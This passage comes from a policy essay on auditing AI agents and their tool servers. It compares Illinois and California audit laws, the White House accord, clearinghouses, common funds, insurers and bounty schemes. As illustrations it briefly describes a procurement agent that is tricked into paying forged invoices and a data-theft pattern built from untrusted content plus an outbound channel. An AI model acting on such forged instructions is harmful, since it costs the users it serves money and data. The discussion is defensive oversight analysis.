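A customer cannot check the hash of a remote server, so the approval would also need an expiry date. The date could depend on the possible harm. For example, a server for weather forecasts might keep its approval for a year, and one that moves money might keep it for a month. These periods are only illustrations, and nobody seems to have established what they should be.

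Connected servers create a harder problem. An agent connected to ten servers has 45 possible pairs and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. A reviewer cannot test them all, and adding an eleventh server roughly doubles the number.

One way to reduce the work is to record what each server makes possible. Simon Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent is exposed to data theft when it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The invoice server supplies the first two. An email server would add the third, so connecting it should trigger a proper review of the whole agent. A calculator that runs on the company's own computer supplies none of the three and might need only a quick check. The rule doesn't cover every danger, so a reviewer would want a fourth category for servers that can do something irreversible, such as paying a bill.

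Even with such shortcuts, the number of changes could overwhelm reviewers. If ten servers each change twice a month, the agent goes through 240 changes a year, too many for any firm to carry out a four-week review after each one.

ETSI TS 104 008, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, suggests handling routine changes with repeated cycles of assessment instead of occasional audits, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026). Some cycles start on a schedule, and others start after a model update, a shift in the data or an unusual result. Software collects evidence, such as logs and test results, and compares it with limits people set in advance. Outside auditors can then examine the reports and evidence.

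For the procurement agent, a program could check each server's functions against the saved list every day. If a description changed, the program could rerun 1,000 test invoices. People would step in if the agent paid more of those invoices incorrectly than before, if its permissions grew, or if the developer replaced the model.

This approach can detect only what someone measures. If nobody thought to include invoices that forge a director's address, the daily results would stay within their limits while the agent remained vulnerable. The evidence also comes from the developer's or customer's systems, so an outside auditor needs some assurance that nobody has altered it.

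A standard would also have to specify who decides whether a change is big enough to require another review. A developer saves time and money by calling a change minor, and the reviewer it pays may be reluctant to disagree. Listing in advance the changes that trigger a review would leave less to dispute. The approval could then lapse automatically when the payment limit rises or the model's version number changes, and the registry or customer could see that it had lapsed.

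## Who should appoint and pay the reviewer

If an approval lapsed automatically after every big change, the procurement agent's developer could no longer avoid a new review by calling a change minor. But it would still choose and pay the next reviewer. Several proposals would take those powers away from developers. The American laws of 2026 let developers keep them, but restrict what developers and reviewers may agree to.

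### Illinois requires an audit and lets the developer pick the auditor

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Act requires yearly audits, starting in 2028, of developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue.

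The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest, and the developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, along with a description of each redaction and the reason for it.

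These rules prevent a developer from paying an auditor extra for a pass and make a bad report hard to hide, but the developer can still choose not to rehire an auditor who writes one. The state also receives the redacted version, so officials can't easily judge whether the redactions were justified, although the developer must keep a full copy.

The auditor checks only whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks, followed it and met related disclosure duties. Since the developer writes the plan, it could pass the audit by following a weak one. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. If an agent paid a few million dollars to fraudsters, the loss would be far below that threshold.

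An unfavourable audit does not block a release. The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

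MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the rules common to Illinois, California and New York as the basis for a national standard. Those rules don't include Illinois's audit requirement, so the endorsement doesn't establish that OpenAI wants compulsory audits everywhere.

### California regulates reviewers without requiring reviews

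California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest or false statements. Nobody has to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

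Under SB 813, a company that hires a reviewer gets a modest legal benefit. If someone sues it over harm from its AI system, the court can treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom argues for a competitive market of licensed verifiers, in which companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity".

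Giving more legal protection to developers that pass a review would persuade more of them to get one, but it would also increase the demand for lenient reviews. If a pass saved a developer $1 million a year in legal costs, it would do so even if the reviewer had been careless. California's weak protection limits this danger, but it gives a developer that doubts its own product little reason to volunteer for a review.

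The second law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors directly. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit, which assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work. Their staff may not discuss taking a job with the client during the audit. Staff also may not work on an audit if they were responsible for its subject matter at the client in the previous 12 months.

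This is stricter than the AEF-1 checklist, which only covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer. However, an earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, while the final text allows job talks as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor's report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any gaps in access. But the report goes to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it. If the client keeps it private, its customers will never learn about those gaps.

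At a committee hearing on an earlier version of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry premature because there was no agreed way to judge an auditor's quality, according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on. The Chamber's objection still has some force because auditors must print their registration number on advertisements, and customers may mistake it for evidence of skill, much as users misread the badges on tool servers. The state will post a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement, but on a government website that few customers will visit.

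More requirements may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

### The White House accord and federal testing

The White House accord of September 2026 leaves even more to developers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of checks that the six signatories promised. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord adds no regulatory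 requirements. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method.

Having the reviewer answer to a board committee does the most to improve the reviewer's incentives. A testing firm that answers to the manager responsible for the launch has to give bad news to the person whose deadline that news threatens. A board committee has less reason to resent the news, though its members also want the company to succeed.

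A government institute that doesn't need the developer's money may still need its permission to test. The American institute, CAISI, tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that these tests are not independent of industry, noting that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The agreements also focus largely on national security, so a problem such as an agent mishandling invoices would be a low priority.

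In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering an executive order to set up a working group of officials and industry executives. The group would develop ways for the government to examine new models before release. One option put the National Security Agency and two other security offices in charge, but a bad review would not necessarily have blocked a release. Hatheway objected to this, and to letting the companies help design their own oversight.

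A law could compel access, as the EU's AI Act does for the European Commission. This would stop a developer from shutting out a strict institute, but the institute would still depend on its political superiors. An administration that wants fast AI development might cut the budget of an institute that keeps recommending delays.

Government testers can also keep their test material secret. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a voluntary programme in which NIST tests models in a closed environment on data their developers haven't seen. The programme's first three tasks involve image analysis, not agents. Testers could similarly hide a set of forged invoices from the procurement agent's developer.

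The table shows how little of this reaches the procurement agent or its servers.

| Rule or scheme | Who chooses the reviewer | Is a review compulsory? | Agent built by a small firm | Tool server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The developer | Yes, every year from 2028 | Not covered | Not covered |
| California SB 813 | The company that wants a review | No | If the developer opts in | Only if it counts as AI |
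| California AB 1405 | The audited company | No, but the auditor must register from 2029 | If the audit concerns compliance with state law | Only if it counts as AI, with the same condition |
| White House accord | Each signatory | Promised but not enforceable | Not covered | Not covered |
| CAISI testing | CAISI, with the developer's agreement | No | Not under the five agreements | Not covered |

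Both California laws define AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. An ordinary payment server probably doesn't meet this definition, because it only carries out the transfer requested. An invoice server that uses a language model to read scanned pages may meet it.

### A common fund and a clearinghouse

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the largest AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which they compare to what large listed companies pay for financial audits.

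A fund removes the developer's power to reward or drop an assessor. If Apollo Research published a harsh report on OpenAI, for example, the fund could still give Apollo the same amount of work the next year. OpenAI could hinder the next review by answering slowly or offering minimal access, so Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for reporting interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

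The companies may try to influence the fund instead. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, bring the founding members together and provide the first money, and that an independent non-profit run the fund with input from industry and civil society. Under their formula, the fund would also depend heavily on its biggest member. If one company spent $100 billion and four others spent $20 billion each, the first would supply $50 million of the $90 million, or 56%. Its threat to leave would be hard to ignore unless members had committed for several years.

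The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, finance them through an opt-in industry fee, and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning them to audits. The proposal compares this to the auditing of public companies, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors.

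The proposal gives two reasons why the government shouldn't do the audits itself: recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and partisan influence on agencies has grown. Private auditors under federal supervision would keep the technical judgement at some distance from politicians, though perhaps not much, because whoever controls the clearinghouse also controls accreditation.

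An opt-in scheme is also weak if customers infer nothing from a missing review, like the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model, because developers then lose no sales by staying out. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have an agent with a serious fault. If 45 of the developers with sound agents join but only 15 of those with faulty agents do, then 35 of the 40 that stay out, or 88%, have faulty agents. A customer who knew this would avoid developers outside the scheme. Even if most customers don't, a few large buyers could give developers a reason to join by refusing to buy agents from outside the scheme.

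### Donors and insurers

Donations can replace developers' fees without any new law, and they already support much of the non-profit work on AI testing. Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and small to support a whole industry of assessors. Hatheway is more hopeful, and would combine donations with public money to fund a network of institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power. The institutes would then rely less on developers for free computing credits, but would still need them for access to unreleased models.

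A donor who wants to prevent catastrophes has little reason to pay for a test of invoice software, because it mainly benefits companies that can afford to pay for it themselves. Donors are therefore more likely to fund tests of the model inside the procurement agent than tests of the agent itself.

An insurer has a better reason to care about how an agent handles invoices, because it pays when the agent fails. One precedent is the association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It became the first TÜV, the kind of organisation that now inspects cars in Germany.

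An insurer that covers many users of the same agent has good reason to pay for a review. Say one insurer covers 500 companies that use the procurement agent, and each has a 3% chance per year of losing $100,000 to forged invoices. Expected losses are $1.5 million a year. If a $60,000 review led to fixes that cut the chance to 1%, expected losses would fall by $1 million a year. A single customer would save only $2,000 a year, so it would never commission the review itself.

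Unfortunately, the same example shows why insurers might refuse this business. Boilers mostly explode one at a time, but a forged invoice that fools one copy of the agent can fool them all. If a fraudster sent it to all 500 customers in the same week, the insurer would owe $50 million, more than 33 years of expected losses. Koivula and Tlaie likewise warn that AI is harder to insure than cars because its risks are systemic.

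An insurer can protect itself without reviewing anything by excluding agents' mistakes from the policy or limiting what it will pay. An insurer that covers the developer also has to pay only what the developer owes, so if the sales contract limits the developer's liability to one month's subscription, a thorough review would save the insurer very little. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want clear liability laws alongside any discounts for reviewed products.

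Setting a fair discount is hard too. An insurer needs to know how much less often agents fail when they have been reviewed, and it can learn this only from several years of claims on agents with and without reviews. Until it has those records, the discount is partly a guess, and competition for customers may push insurers to set it too high.

### Random draws, second checks and rewards for outsiders

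A fund or clearinghouse could assign reviewers at random and have a second team recheck some of their work, as in the Gujarat pollution audits. The rechecks matter even when the developer has no say in choosing the reviewer, because a flat fee alone gives a reviewer no reason to work hard.

For example, a clearinghouse might recheck 20% of reviews, using a second team that finds a concealed fault three times out of four. Any given concealed fault would then have a 15% chance of being exposed by a recheck. With an independent 5% chance that customers discover it, the overall chance of discovery is about 19%. In the earlier example of the testing firm, honesty was more profitable once the chance of discovery exceeded 15%, even though the developer could withdraw future work. Under a random draw, the developer couldn't do that, so honesty would also cost the firm less.

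The clearinghouse could also pay outsiders for each serious fault they find in an approved agent. This would encourage a wide range of people to look for faults, including some who think more like fraudsters than the accredited firms do. The money could come from the fees, or from a deposit that the original reviewer loses if it missed something it should have caught.

The reward needed to attract outsiders rises as reviewers get better. If a search costs an outsider $5,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a fault, any reward above $25,000 makes it worthwhile. If reviewers improve and the chance falls to 2%, the reward must exceed $250,000, or outsiders will stop looking just when the remaining faults are hardest to find. A criminal might also pay more for a working forgery than the clearinghouse does.

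Outside reviewers need legal protection as well as money. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) presents a plan by the researcher Deb Raji for auditors who have no contract with the company they examine. She says some companies have responded to such auditors with civil suits or charges under anti-hacking laws. Under her plan, a national system for reporting incidents would help set audit priorities, an oversight board would certify auditors, and a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission would arrange their access to data.

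Raji's plan predates today's agents and responded to harms such as wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. But it would suit agents fairly well, because without it, someone who sends a forged invoice to test an agent could be accused of fraud. A clearinghouse could offer a test account with play money, where outsiders may attack the agent freely. Such tests would not reveal an invoice server that quietly copies data.

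### The procurement agent under two arrangements

Two cases illustrate how the choice of arrangement could affect the procurement agent. In both, a firm finds that the agent pays forged invoices if the email appears to come from the finance director. In the first, the developer chooses the firm and voluntarily follows the independence rules in California's AB 1405. In the second, the developer opts into a clearinghouse. The accreditation, industry fee and neutral assignment come from the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, and the other details are invented.

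| Stage | Developer chooses | Clearinghouse assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The developer gets three quotes and picks one | The clearinghouse draws one of six accredited firms that know payment systems |
| Payment | $60,000 from the developer to the firm | $75,000 from the developer to the clearinghouse: $60,000 for the review, $12,000 towards rechecks and $3,000 for administration |
| Unfavourable report | Goes to the developer | Goes to the developer and the clearinghouse on the same day |
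| Cuts to the report | The developer decides what customers see | The developer asks, and the clearinghouse decides |
| Next attempt | Any firm | The same firm |
| What customers can learn | Whatever the developer shows them | That this version failed, and whether a later one passed |

In the first arrangement, an honest developer fixes the fault and asks the firm to test the agent again, but a less honest one can keep the report private and hire a second firm without telling it about the first review. If the second firm misses the fault, customers get a signed report that doesn't mention it, even though the reviewer followed every rule on independence.

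The clearinghouse prevents this by keeping the failure on record and sending the next version back to the same firm. If the developer disputes the finding, a second firm can rerun the forged-email test in a day or two and see whether the agent pays. A dispute over how serious the fault is would take longer to settle.

The developer could also leave the scheme after a bad report and release the agent anyway. The clearinghouse can't forbid this, so it should at least be able to publish that the agent failed. But that rule would make nervous developers less likely to join.

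The first arrangement has some advantages. It can start immediately, and the developer's engineers may tell a firm that the developer trusts about problems they would hide from a stranger. It also doesn't depend on one institution. A clearinghouse that became careless or too friendly with the industry would weaken every review it arranged, whereas a lax firm weakens only its own clients' reviews.

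### Delay, scarce experts, leaks and small developers

The clearinghouse is slower. The review takes 20 working days, the draw and contracts take a week, and disputes over cuts take two weeks, for a total of 35 working days. A developer that releases a new version every month would never catch up. It could submit only major versions, while the clearinghouse does its rechecks on a saved copy after release. Minor versions would then go unreviewed, and some may contain serious faults.

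Reviewers are scarce under either arrangement. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of an older US government report, already quoted a warning of a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. If a team of three spent 20 days reviewing each of 1,000 agents a year, and other teams rechecked a fifth of the reviews with the same effort, the work would occupy about 330 people full time. More money could attract some experts from developers, but for the first few years a fund might mainly raise the salaries of people who already review agents.

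Every additional person who sees confidential material could leak it. Under a clearinghouse, the people with access include the assigned firm, the team that rechecks its work and the officials who decide on cuts. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on the premises. These restrictions protect secrets but make a review harder to check. A second team can't easily repeat a test if the first had to leave its notes behind, so developers would at least have to keep the notes and the tested version in a sealed archive.

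Fees are hardest on small developers. The $75,000 in the example is 15% of yearly revenue for a developer that earns $500,000, but only 0.015% for one that earns $500 million. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting developers below its thresholds, but this leaves their customers with no required review. A clearinghouse could charge in proportion to revenue, so that large developers subsidise small ones. Large developers would probably object to paying for their competitors' reviews, and they could leave if the scheme were opt-in.

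Small developers would also benefit from sharing reviews. When several connect to the same payment server, one review of that server could serve them all, and the server's operator could pay for it. Each developer would then pay only for a review of its own agent and how it uses the server. But the operator would have to notify the clearinghouse of every change to the server.
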